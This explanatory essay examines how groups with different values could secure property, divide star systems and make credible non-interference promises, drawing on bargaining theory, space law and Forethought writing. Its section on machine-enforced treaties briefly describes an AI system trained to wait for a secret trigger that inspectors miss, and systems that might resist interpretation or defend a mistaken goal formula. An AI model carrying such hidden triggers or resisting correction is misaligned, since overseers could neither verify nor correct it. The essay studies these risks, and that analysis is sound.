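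During the California gold rush, a system of property rights formed and then broke down within a few years. When miners began arriving in 1848, no government was protecting claims. According to Boyce and Bruner, the miners held meetings, usually decided by majority vote how large a claim could be, and helped one another drive off "claim jumpers". There were at most 10,000 miners by the end of that year. Another 40,000 people arrived in 1849, and claims became much harder to protect. Boyce and Bruner think that once there were so many miners, each left protection to the others. The facts also fit Grafen's explanation, because early arrivals who found a river taken could move to another one.

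Krier concludes that each explanation covers only part of the history. Unplanned convergence can explain simple rights, including rights to things whose owner is away. On the Yorkshire coast, for example, people who gathered driftwood marked their piles with two stones, and other gatherers left the piles alone. But conventions have to be crude to work, so they can't explain mortgages or shared ownership of a lake. These took deliberate design, usually by a governing authority. Rights to star systems would probably need design too, because the systems are so valuable and it is so unclear what would count as possessing one.

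### An experiment on paying for protection

The groups could fund their common protection voluntarily, without a ruler to tax them. *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights* (Bruner and Boyce, 2013) tested whether people would do this. The 56 subjects played 20 rounds in anonymous groups of two or four, which a computer reshuffled after every round. In each round, a subject could divide $10 between production, conflict, protection and savings.

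A dollar of production became $5, but other members of the group could take it. Spending on conflict helped a subject both to keep their own production and to take other people's. Spending on protection went into a common pot that made everyone's production safer, and so left the contributor less able to take from others. The share of their own production that a subject kept was

(Y + x) / (Y + X),

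where Y is the pot, x is what that subject spent on conflict, and X is what the whole group spent on it. In a pair with $6 in the pot, where each spent $2 on conflict, each kept 80 per cent of their own production and took 20 per cent of the other's.

Some subjects made all their choices at once. In theory they should put nothing in the pot, because a dollar spent on conflict does more for them than one spent on protection. Other subjects contributed to the pot first, saw how much it held, and then divided what they had left. In theory they should contribute, because a fuller pot gives everyone less reason to spend on conflict afterwards. The table shows how subjects divided their money on average, with the predictions in brackets.

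| Group | Protection | Conflict | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs choosing all at once | 2% (0%) | 54% (50%) | 41% (50%) |
| Fours choosing all at once | 2% (0%) | 63% (80%) | 28% (20%) |
| Pairs paying for protection first | 10% (30%) | 42% (0%) | 47% (70%) |
| Fours paying for protection first | 11% (20%) | 47% (40%) | 39% (40%) |

Paying for protection first raised production by about 14 per cent in pairs and 37 per cent in fours. But subjects contributed much less than the theory predicted, contributed less as the rounds went on, and still spent over 40 per cent of their money on conflict. They couldn't talk, build a reputation or punish anyone, so neighbours who expected to deal with one another for a million years might do better. On the other hand, no subject could wipe out another, whereas one group of star systems might be able to wipe out its neighbour.

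The same theory predicts that three groups like those in the ninety systems would each spend two thirds of their income on conflict if they made all their choices at once. If they spent on protection first, each would spend a quarter of its income on protection and a quarter on conflict, leaving half for production. With ten groups, each would spend 73 per cent on conflict even with protection chosen first. A few large owners may therefore be able to secure their property more easily than many small owners could.

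### What secure property would let a minority do

With secure property rights, the welfare group could stop competing and still keep its third of the region. Once every system had an owner, the expanders couldn't gain more territory unless somebody gave or sold it to them. A value system with few followers, or followers who were bad at fighting, could last as long as they kept caring about it.

Owners whose property is secure can also wait to use it. Suppose the welfare group could create twice as many flourishing lives from a system by leaving it untouched for a million years. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the annual risk of losing the system was below about 7 in 10 million. If the risk was higher, the group would do better to use the system at once, even though this would waste half its potential.

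Property also lets groups that want different things trade. If the religious group cares about one system where its founder lived, and the welfare group cares only about how many lives a system can support, the religious group might give three ordinary systems for the sacred one. Both groups would then have more of what they value without either persuading the other.

But an owner can lose secure property without anyone breaking the rules. If the welfare group sold 1 per cent of its remaining territory every thousand years to pay for present comforts, it would have sold half after about 69,000 years. It could also lose territory by failing to repay a loan. The expanders would be patient buyers, because they have little else to spend their income on. A group that wants its share to last may need to restrict what its later members can sell or borrow against.

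Absentee owners face another problem. Hartley (2019), in *The continuing evolution of ownership*, points out that people seldom keep what they are the first to acquire. Hunters share large game with their group, subjects hand over goods to their rulers, and under modern property law people transfer resources to whoever holds the legal title. In Hartley's model, people keep what they gather as long as

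(1 − P)v > f + c,

where v is the value of the resource, P is the chance that someone who demands it wins the fight, f is the cost of fighting and c is the cost of gathering it. If v is 10, f is 2 and c is 3, those who gather a resource will keep it unless whoever demands it has at least an even chance of winning.

Colonists 1,000 light-years from home would have little to fear from the group that sent them, so P would be low and they might keep everything. Hartley adds that people hand over resources under modern property law because they expect future returns, so the arrangement may come under pressure when resources become scarce. The welfare group might therefore own a distant system that its colonists no longer treated as the group's property, and it would have to rely on them sharing its values.

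### Would a border guard be a singleton?

The groups could create an authority to police their borders and do nothing else. Krier notes that such an authority could solve the problem of valuable resources, since it would only have to enforce existing rights rather than invent new ones. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that such an authority could form without anyone planning it. People would hire private associations to protect them, and the strongest association in an area would gradually become a minimal state.

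*Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) tested Nozick's idea in a laboratory, with discouraging results. Subjects could use a commodity to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves, and some could also form groups and pool their resources. Letting them form groups did not lead to more cooperation.

If the border guard could defeat all the owners combined, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if its official duties were modest. Only its own goals would stop it from moving the borders.

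A weaker guard could be a real alternative. Suppose each of the three groups has an income of 1, and an attacker must spend twice as much as the defenders to win. Alone, the welfare group would have to spend just over 0.5 to hold off the expanders. Instead, it and the religious group could each contribute 0.17 to a shared guard and spend 0.18 on their own defence. If the expanders attacked either group, they would face 0.52 and would need 1.04 to win, which is more than they have. If the guard attacked either group, it would need 0.36 but have only 0.34. The two groups would then be safe from both threats by spending 0.35 each instead of just over 0.5.

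This arrangement fails if the guard joins the expanders or is too far away when they attack. It also fails if the expanders' income grows by more than 4 per cent while the others' stays the same. Unlike a singleton, a weak guard could not forbid such growth and could only ask for larger contributions. To see a threat coming, the guard would also have to inspect what owners were building inside their borders. A weak guard therefore suits groups that are already roughly equal and likely to remain so.

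In Boyce and Bruner's model, a king who taxes his subjects to pay for protection can end conflict completely, but he then has reason to keep the gains for himself. Their historical example is William the Conqueror, who declared all the land in England his own after 1066. When he needed money, he sometimes took back land he had granted and sold it to someone else. In 1215, some 2,000 earls, barons and knights marched on London and made King John accept Magna Carta, which restricted his power to tax them or take their property. They could do this because they had kept their own weapons. Owners who disarmed completely and trusted the guard could not do the same.

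### Who would own what at the start?

MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that if star systems are defence-dominant, the initial allocation of territory and resources among groups could last indefinitely. Owners might later trade systems or give them away, but what a group can buy depends on what it already has, so the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether immortal rivals with conflicting values would fight until one had wiped out the rest. MacAskill's argument assumes that they couldn't win such fights without unacceptable losses. That is a strong assumption for neighbouring stars, where Millidge expects defenders to have only a small advantage. If Millidge is right, the initial distribution of property would last only if something else also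 protected it, such as a convention or a guard.

MacAskill says that under "finders keepers", or first possession, the groups with the most power when settlement begins would take most of the systems, while in an auction the richest groups would. He adds that a more principled procedure could also turn out badly if its principles were mistaken. Applying several rules to the ninety systems shows how much the choice of rule could matter.

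Under first possession, if the expanders can launch six of every ten probes, the welfare group three and the religious group one, they would end up with about 54, 27 and 9 systems respectively. First possession needs no authority to allocate systems, but it rewards speed and encourages everyone to waste resources on a race. It also requires agreement on what counts as taking possession. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court ruled that a hunter gains ownership of a wild animal by catching it, not by chasing it, because a rule based on pursuit would cause endless quarrels. By that reasoning, a group wouldn't own a star just because its probe was on the way. It is still unclear whether one small probe on one moon should be enough to claim the star and all its planets.

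Equal division would give each group 30 systems, but everyone would first have to agree on what counts as a group. If the expanders split into ten bands before the division, there would be twelve groups, and the expanders would get 75 systems instead of 30. Counting individuals instead of groups would reward whoever could copy minds fastest. The founders could prevent both tricks by using a list made on a fixed date, but anyone who came into existence later would get nothing and might become one of Grafen's desperados.

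In an auction, a group can concentrate its money on the systems it cares about most, so the religious group could probably buy its sacred places. If the systems were otherwise identical, and the groups' wealth was in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2, they would get 45, 27 and 18 systems. The auctioneer could make this fairer by dividing the proceeds equally, though the money would be of little use if nothing worth buying were left. An auction also requires a seller, and groups that could take the systems themselves might not accept that anyone had the right to sell them.

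The three groups could also reserve some of the territory. They might take 20 systems each and leave 30 for groups that didn't exist yet. If one new group claimed a system every million years, the reserve would last 30 million years, and until then landless groups would have a reason to wait. But the reserved systems would have no owner to defend them, so other groups would be tempted to take them. Somebody would have to guard them, and the guards could easily end up keeping them.

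A rule also has to be acceptable to those who could do better by ignoring it. Expanders who can take 54 systems in a race have no obvious reason to accept 30. But if the race would consume half of everything, they would get only 27 usable systems, so an equal share would be better for them, provided they want territory and not speed for its own sake. The religious group might give up part of its share in return for better protection, since it needs only one safe system. Whether the groups would keep such a bargain depends on whether they can trust one another's promises.

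### What does space law settle today?

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state can appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. More than 110 states are parties, including all the major space powers. The treaty also makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and most lawyers conclude that a company can't own land there either, since no state could grant it a valid title. States keep ownership of the objects they launch.

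The treaty is less clear about materials that someone removes from a celestial body. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and elsewhere in space, and states that this isn't a claim of sovereignty. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, also state that extracting resources isn't in itself national appropriation. Other governments and some lawyers dispute this reading. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international body to manage their use. But fewer than twenty states have joined it, and none of them has launched people into space on its own.

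Under the interpretation these national laws adopt, nobody can own an asteroid, but a company could eventually own all of its material by mining it. Similarly, a group that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would own the panels and could use the energy they collected without claiming to own the Sun. A ban on owning territory might therefore do little to stop one group from taking most of what makes the territory valuable.

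Krier's analysis of the commons suggests another problem with the national laws, which let companies keep what they take from territory that nobody owns. People overuse a shared resource partly because each person can keep whatever they take. If they had to share it, they would have less reason to take too much, though they might also do too little work. By letting companies keep what they take, the laws encourage the kind of race that property rights could prevent.

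The Outer Space Treaty has no court or police force of its own. Any party can withdraw by giving a year's written notice, so a state could leave and then claim the asteroid belt without breaking the treaty.

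## Can groups with different values credibly promise to leave each other alone?

The Outer Space Treaty works only while states still want what they agreed to. If neighbours in the ninety systems promised to leave one another alone, they would also have to keep wanting what they agreed to, but for far longer. The religious group might believe the welfare group's promise today and still wonder what the welfare group will want, and be able to do, in a thousand years.

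### What would the promise say?

A non-interference commitment has to specify whom it binds, what counts as interference and what ends it. If only a group's present leaders make the promise, a faction that later breaks away can claim it never agreed. The promise therefore has to cover successors, colonists and any machines or new minds the group creates, and the group has to be able to control them all, which may already be impossible for some of them. If a probe leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a recall order sent a year later takes 99 years to catch it, and by then the probe may have landed in a neighbour's system.

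Invasion clearly counts as interference, and shading a neighbour's solar panels probably does too. Persuasion is harder to classify. The religious group may think it has a duty to send preachers, while the welfare group may treat a message as an attack if it is designed to convert the AI systems that guard the group. Spying is also hard to classify, because neither group can tell whether the other is keeping its word without some inspection. A short list of forbidden acts leaves loopholes, but a long one makes accidental breaches more likely and gives a group that wants a war more excuses to start one.

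A fixed end date is risky if striking first is an advantage. If the promise lapses in the year 1000, each side has reason to attack in 999, and anyone who expects that has reason to attack in 998. A right to withdraw is safer, provided the notice period gives the other side enough time to prepare its defences. The groups also have to decide what happens after a breach. If any breach cancels the whole promise, one stray probe could start a war, so it may be better to require the offender to withdraw and pay compensation. They also have to decide whether anything a neighbour does at home could void the promise.

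### Why would a group that wants to dominate offer one?

A group that threatens everyone gives everyone a reason to unite against it. Suppose one group has half of a region's military strength, ten others have a twentieth each, and a side's chance of winning a war is its share of the strength on the battlefield. If the ten unite, the large group has an even chance of winning. If it promises to leave five of them alone and they stay out of the war, its chance rises to two in three. If the five join it, its chance is three in four. The large group has to give up any claim to a quarter of the region, but it still dominates if it wins.

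A weak group might accept the large group's promise because resisting would be worse. If all ten resist, each has an even chance of surviving, so a group that cares only about survival should accept the promise if the large group is more likely than not to keep it. Once five others have joined the large group, those still resisting have only a one-in-four chance, so one of them might accept a promise that it thinks has a 30 per cent chance of being kept. A group that wants to dominate can therefore divide its opponents even with promises they think will probably be broken.

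The five groups that the winner spared have most to fear after its victory. If we ignore war damage, the winner then holds three times as much as all five together, and it no longer needs their help.

### How much does dividing gain?

Suppose two equally strong groups can either fight over all the resources or divide them equally. A war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. Each group would have an even chance of getting 80 per cent, so fighting gives it an expected 40 per cent. Dividing gives each group 50 per cent for certain.

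This determines the choice for the welfare group, which values every system equally. For other groups, the choice depends on how much they value additional resources. The table scores each outcome from 0 to 1, where 1 is the value of having everything.

| What the group values | Half for certain | Fighting | Smallest share it would accept to avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every system equally | 0.50 | 0.40 | 40% |
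| Extra systems less and less (value is the square root of its share) | 0.71 | 0.45 | 20% |
| One safe system | 1.00 | 0.50 | One system |
| Nothing less than three quarters of the total | 0 | 0.50 | 75% |

A group whose values have diminishing returns gains most from dividing and would accept a poor deal to avoid war, so its rival may offer it little more than 20 per cent. A group that needs 75 per cent gets nothing from an even division, so it fights. A group that needs 90 per cent has no reason to divide evenly or to fight, because even a victory would leave it with only 80 per cent.

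Two groups that each need nearly everything could draw lots, with the winner taking the whole region undamaged. Fearon (1995) mentions in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. But the loser of a lottery for the whole region still has its army. If it needs three quarters of the total, it has no chance of getting that by honouring the result, but an even chance if it fights.

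Fearon shows that the gain from dividing is very general. If side A would win a war with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, then both prefer any division that gives A a share between

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

In the example, *p* is 0.5 and each side expects war to lose it a tenth of the prize, so any split that gives A 40 to 60 per cent leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting. If A had a 70 per cent chance of winning, the range would be 60 to 80 per cent. A's greater strength would get it a larger share without giving it a reason to fight. The result requires that war causes losses, that neither side likes gambling with its survival, and that the sides can divide the prize finely or compensate each other.

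A peaceful settlement also requires both sides to agree roughly on who would win a war. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each demands at least 60 per cent of what is in dispute, and no division can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, before which Russia refused to make real concessions because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan had better information about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

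### A deal that both sides want and can't make

Even groups that know everything about each other may fail to reach a deal, because one of them will later have reason to break it. This is the commitment problem, and Fearon's model shows how it can lead to war.

Suppose that the welfare group would now have a 70 per cent chance of beating the religious group, but that the religious group is building up its industry, and from the next period on the welfare group's chance will be only 30 per cent. Let control of the whole region for one period be worth 1. Each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so controlling everything for ever is worth

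1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

War reduces what each side gets by 10 per cent of the prize in every period, or 1.0 in total. If the welfare group attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.0.

If the welfare group waits, the religious group will be the one that can expect 6.0 from a war. The religious group will then refuse any lasting deal that gives it less than 60 per cent, so the welfare group can't count on more than 40 per cent, worth 4.0 then and 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 today. The religious group could also hand over the entire region for the present period, which adds 1. The best peace it can credibly offer is therefore worth 4.6, so the welfare group attacks.

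In Fearon's own version, the outlook for peace is worse. The rising side sets the terms and later leaves the declining side just enough to keep it from fighting. Here that is 20 per cent, so peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8 to the declining side.

Both groups would do better than they do by fighting if they could bind themselves to a permanent 70:30 split. The split would be worth 7.0 to the welfare group and 3.0 to the religious group, compared with 6.0 and 2.0 from war. The religious group would gladly promise to keep to it and might mean it. But from the next period on, it could get 6.0 by fighting instead of 3.0 by keeping its word, and the welfare group knows this. The promise therefore isn't credible, even though neither group has lied, misjudged the other or changed its mind.

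Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, not a war of conquest. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the same reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence, when its rivals might expect to lose a great deal of power very quickly.

A second kind of commitment problem comes from the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two equal groups each expect war to cost them 10 per cent of the prize. If whoever attacks first wins 55 per cent of the time, each needs at least 45 per cent of the prize to leave the other alone, so an even split is safe. If the first to attack wins 65 per cent of the time, each needs at least 55 per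 cent, and no split can satisfy both. Expecting to deal with each other for a million years doesn't help, because a group that has been wiped out can't punish its attacker, though a third group that was watching might.

Concessions can also weaken the side that makes them. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Czechoslovak borderlands, which contained much of the country's fortifications. Six months later Germany occupied Prague almost without a fight. The welfare group would face the same danger if it tried to secure peace by giving its neighbour a system from which the neighbour could attack the group's remaining systems.

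Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts of power cause the problem in all three cases. He adds that peace can also fail when staying safe takes more resources than trying to remove the threat. In the units used above, two equal groups that each hold half the region have 5.0 each before spending on arms. A war would give each an expected 4.0 if the winner could then disarm. So if each group has to spend more than a tenth of the whole prize on arms in every period, it does better by fighting, even though neither is getting stronger. A promise that let both groups disarm would solve this problem, but disarming also makes a group easier to betray.

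### What would remove the problem?

A slower shift of power gives the declining side time to collect its share. Suppose the welfare group's chance of winning falls by 10 points a period over four periods instead of by 40 points at once. If the religious group lets the welfare group have everything until the fall is over, and 40 per cent afterwards, peace is worth 6.06 to the welfare group, just above the 6.0 it could get by attacking. If the religious group drives the hardest bargain it can, the fall has to be slower still, about 4 points a period, to prevent an attack.

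Making the shift visible can also help. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes research by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on military investments that take time to pay off. If rivals can see such an investment begin, the threat of preventive war deters it. In the example, the religious group gets 3.0 from a 70:30 peace and 2.0 from a war, so it wouldn't start building warships if it knew the welfare group would notice and attack. Debs and Monteiro conclude that such build-ups lead to war only if rivals are unsure whether they are happening.

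That helps less if one side's power grows without any decision to arm, for instance because its economy grows faster. News of a build-up at a distant star may also arrive too late for an attack to prevent it.

Strong defences can make the promise almost unnecessary, because each group then does better by leaving the other alone. If an attacker never has more than a 40 per cent chance of winning, however power shifts, an attack is worth at most 3.0, while keeping half the region is worth 5.0.

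Without such defences, the side that is growing stronger could hand over a hostage, meaning something it would lose if it broke its word. In the original example, the welfare group prefers peace only if it gets about 56 per cent of the region from the next period on, even if it gets everything in the present one. That leaves the religious group with 44 per cent, worth 4.4, whereas a war would bring it 6.0. The hostage must therefore be worth at least 1.6 to the religious group, more than the whole region produces in one and a half periods. A holy system within easy reach of the welfare group's weapons might be valuable enough.

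Hostages secure a promise only while the side that gave them can't get them back. When King John II of France was released from English captivity in 1360, his son Louis was one of the hostages for his ransom. Louis escaped in 1363. John voluntarily returned to London and died there, but few treaties can rely on a ruler to do that.

The groups could also divide control of their weapons, so that no warship can leave port unless both sides approve. But whoever physically holds a ship could replace the locks that enforce this. If that takes a year, the other side gets at most a year's warning.

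An outside guarantor has to be strong enough to punish a breach and still willing to do so when one occurs. In 1839, five powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. One of them was Prussia, which later led the unification of Germany, and in 1914 Germany invaded Belgium. Britain kept its promise and went to war, but Germany still occupied most of Belgium for four years. A guarantee may therefore deter an attack but do little to protect the victim if deterrence fails.

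### Treaties that machines enforce

In Fearon's model, the religious group's promise fails because the group's future leaders will be free to break it. In his essay on lock-in for Forethought, MacAskill proposes taking away that freedom. Two countries would agree on a treaty and build an AGI system whose goal is to enforce it. They would also build every AI system and robot in their armies and police forces to obey the treaty, refer unclear cases to the AGI system and stop anyone from building forces that don't obey the treaty. If the religious group's later leaders ordered an attack, their fleet would not carry it out.

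A 70:30 split would then hold after the balance of power changed, and both groups would avoid the war. MacAskill thinks some such treaties would probably appeal to both sides for that reason, though not necessarily permanent ones.

Each side would first have to verify several things about the other, most basically that the systems it inspects are the ones that will do the fighting. Suppose the religious group has 1,000 factories, and inspectors visit 100 of them at random. If the group needs 20 factories to build a secret fleet, the inspectors have about an 88 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them. If it needs only one factory that can copy itself, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

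The inspectors also have to know what goals the systems have. MacAskill says that future advances in interpretability, the study of how AI systems compute their outputs, could make it possible "in principle at least" to read an AGI system's goals from its internal workings. *AGI and Lock-in* reports that by 2023 a team at OpenAI had, with a great deal of work, understood one small part of a neural network in detail. People couldn't do this for a whole network, but many copies of an AGI system might be able to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually develop highly transparent AGI if it chose its systems partly for transparency and was willing to spend heavily on analysing them. They also acknowledge arguments that very capable systems might resist interpretation.

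That estimate concerns an institution that checks its own systems. Rivals who check each other's systems have a harder task, because the builder may be trying to deceive the inspector. The builder could train a system to wait for a secret signal that the testers are unlikely to guess. The two groups could avoid this problem by designing the systems together from the start, but each would still have to trust the computers used to train the systems and the factories that made the chips.

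Inspection can also weaken the side that submits to it. Inspectors who understand exactly how a fleet will react to every situation may find a way to defeat it. Japan faced the same problem in 1904, when it couldn't prove its strength without giving away its plans. A sealed machine could perhaps do the inspecting and report only whether the fleet complies, but then both sides would have to verify the machine.

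Finally, the systems must keep agreeing about what the treaty means. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution with complicated goals might do best to centralize interpretation and check only that its other systems intend to follow that interpretation. If the systems were spread across distant stars, a central interpreter would be too slow for anything urgent.

The proposal is untested, because nobody has built an AGI system or persuaded a rival to trust one with its army. Countries would also need these tools most while AI was quickly changing the balance of power, which may be before anyone has had time to develop them.

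### Successors with merged goals

Two groups could go further and replace their separate forces with a single successor whose goals match their bargain. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with serious disagreements might jointly design AI systems whose goals represent all their interests, then give those systems enough military power to enforce the compromise. The paper calls this speculative, but it would remove the cause of the commitment problem, because the party that grew stronger would no longer have separate goals that gave it a reason to cheat.

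The groups would have to take care over how they combined their goals. It might seem natural to give the welfare group's goals a weight of 0.6 and the religious group's a weight of 0.4. If *x* is the share of systems that goes to flourishing lives, and each group values every system equally, the successor would then maximise

0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*).

This is largest when *x* is 1, so the religious group would get nothing at all. If the successor instead maximised

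*x*<sup>0.6</sup> × (1 − *x*)<sup>0.4</sup>,

it would choose an *x* of 0.6, and each group would get the share it had bargained for. A mistake in the formula could be as disastrous as a betrayal, and it would be harder to put right, since the successor would defend the formula it had.

Each side must also give up its old forces. If the religious group secretly keeps a fleet that serves only that group's values, it gets the welfare group's cooperation and can still attack. Merging therefore requires the same inspections as a treaty.

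### What could groups with different values trade?

Groups that could trust one another's promises could trade as well as avoid war. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that trade between value systems might bring enormous gains. They use the analogy of a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can collect most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most of the owners would rather have his money.

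In their main example, most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar future, and a smaller group wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each side would get a future close to the best it could imagine, even if one was much weaker when they made the deal.

Such trades are possible because groups may want different kinds of star system, care about different places, or differ in their patience or attitude to risk. Sometimes they can also share the same resources. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose two groups hold 30 systems each, and each group values a shared society 80 per cent as much as the one it would have built alone. The 60 shared systems are then worth as much to each group as 48 systems of its own, instead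 of the 30 it started with. If each group valued the shared society only 40 per cent as much, the 60 systems would be worth 24, and the groups would do better to stay apart.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much smaller gains when both groups value every extra system equally and neither minds waiting. One group's best use of a system is then likely to be so specific that a compromise would be worth little to the other. Groups whose values seem close may even have less to trade. Two sects that both value worship, but of different gods, compete for the same things, while either might easily make a deal with a group that cares mainly about nature.

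This makes the timing of a bargain important. People of ordinary means might be satisfied with the comforts they want most. Once they are immensely rich, they already have these and may still want as many galaxies as possible, so they would be much harder to satisfy with a small share. The bargain's rules also matter, because a majority that can ban whatever it doesn't value may ban the things a minority hoped to trade for.

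Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make trade easier by finding deals and by making contracts "iron-clad". They don't show how AI would make contracts iron-clad, so their optimism depends on the same unproven verification methods.

### The danger of threats

A group that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard threats as a serious danger to futures based on trade. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he does, Bob may think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

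The technology that made the religious group's promise believable could also make extortion much more effective. An ordinary blackmailer may be bluffing, but a threat that machines were certain to carry out would not be a bluff.

A simple non-interference commitment wouldn't prevent this, because Alice mistreats the animals on her own land and hasn't attacked, seized or reshaped anything that belongs to Bob. To cover her threat, the promise would also have to forbid her to do things at home *because* Bob hates them, which requires judging her motives. A judge might ask what she would have done if Bob had never existed, but she could easily claim that she had always wanted to keep animals that way.

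Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage if bad outcomes count for more than good ones. For example, if one system in a hundred is devoted to carrying out threats, the harm there could outweigh the good in the other 99. Threats that are never carried out are also harmful, because people with decent values may be less willing to make them and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

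The victim could try to make threats pointless by committing never to give in. Fearon notes that small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose to show others that they are hard to subdue. But if the blackmailer has already committed to carrying out its threat, a refusal brings about the disaster, so each side has reason to commit first.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth. Little public writing about threats exists, partly because discussing them might make them more likely. They think it's worth trying hard to prevent threats, even at considerable expense, but they aren't sure that all the parties would accept a legal system that prevented them, or that such a system would last.

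### Groups that can't be bought off

Fearon's result assumes that fighting is itself a loss to both sides, which may not be true of an expansion-only group. In his formula, the range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two sides' losses from fighting added together. If fighting loses the welfare group 10 per cent of the prize, but the expanders value the fighting itself at 10 per cent, the total is zero and no deal would leave both sides better off than war.

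Giving the expanders territory in return for peace makes matters worse. Suppose they and the welfare group each hold 30 systems, and the welfare group gives up five. The expanders now have 35 systems to its 25, and they use the new ones to build warships because they have no other use for them. If the welfare group gives up another five, the expanders have 40 systems to its 20 and are twice as strong. The religious group might use the same five systems to build shrines, which would not make it more dangerous.

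The expanders might still sign a truce while they were weak or had empty stars to settle, and they would keep it as long as it helped them expand. But once no empty stars were left, their promises would hinder further expansion, so their neighbours would do better to rely on defences and on promises to one another.

### When the values behind a promise change

Some groups would keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it. The religious group, for example, might regard its word as sacred. A neighbour that knew this could trust the group without inspecting its fleet, but only as long as the belief lasted. If later generations came to think their ancestors had been wrong to swear an oath to unbelievers, they might feel free, or even obliged, to break it.

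The risk that at least one group will reject its promise grows with the number of groups. Suppose each group has a one-in-a-million chance every year of rejecting its promise. With two groups, the chance that both still accept their promises after 100,000 years is about 82 per cent. With ten groups, the chance that all of them do is about 37 per cent.

The fear of drift can also start a war before any drift has happened. In Fearon's model, peace can fail even though each side's motives never change. If the welfare group also suspects that the religious group will become less tolerant as it grows stronger, the welfare group has even more reason to attack while it can win.

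Machine enforcement protects the promise from this kind of change, but it can also trap both sides in an agreement that neither wants any more. They could allow themselves to cancel it by mutual consent. Blackmailers might then extort the weaker side's consent, or someone might obtain it by persuading that side to change its values.

The group that a promise protects can change too. The welfare group may have promised not to interfere with a quiet religious order whose members could leave whenever they liked. Ten thousand years later, the members' descendants might be creating minds to punish for heresy. The same promise would then protect something the welfare group would never have agreed to protect.

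## Where should non-interference stop?

If the religious group's descendants start creating minds to punish for heresy, the welfare group has to choose between keeping its promise and helping the victims. The choice is hard only if there are good reasons to leave other groups alone. Some are practical, such as avoiding war. Others would apply even if the welfare group were strong enough to break its word without risk.

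The welfare group may be wrong about what makes a life go well. If it made all its neighbours like itself, nobody would be left to show it the mistake. People may also have a right to run their own lives, even if they run them badly.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick proposed a framework in which people could found any kind of community, recruit members and leave when they liked, while something like a minimal state kept the peace. His argument relied mainly on human ignorance. He compared anyone who designs a perfect society to cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. He also thought people differ too much for any one kind of community to suit everyone, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes the framework as a way of making discoveries.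 Communities that suit their members grow and are imitated, and the others change or lose people.

He also noted that about 6 per cent of Israeli adults in the 1970s chose to live in a kibbutz, a socialist community. A way of life that 94 per cent of people turn down may still be right for the rest, and it might not survive if the majority chose for everyone.

Nozick's framework allows utopians who want only their own community and missionaries who try to persuade everyone else, but not "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern. Ralf Bader points out that Nozick meant this part of his book to support the minimal state without any moral premises. But excluding imperialists seems to require the premise that coercion is wrong. If the aim were only to learn, people might learn more by letting communities fight and seeing which could defend themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia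 of Philosophy suggests that Nozick could answer that nobody knows enough about utopia to have good reason to force it on others.

That answer might persuade a group with doubts, but not one that is certain of its values. Ignorance is also a weak reason for tolerating the worst behaviour. The welfare group can be very unsure what the best life is and still be fairly sure that it doesn't involve torture.

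### What is a neighbour's own business?

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the complaint that groups with different values will kill people or take what belongs to others from the complaint that they will waste their own resources. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who fill their garages with paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards, the paperclips are their own business, and Carlsmith calls the desire to stop them a meddling preference.

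Suppose the sect legally gains control of most of the future's resources through hard work and cooperation. It leaves everyone else safe and with plenty of room, but turns most of the galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he doesn't think it would justify the violence that people may use against an invader. On his view, the welfare group may race the sect to empty star systems, but it becomes the aggressor if it seizes systems the sect already owns.

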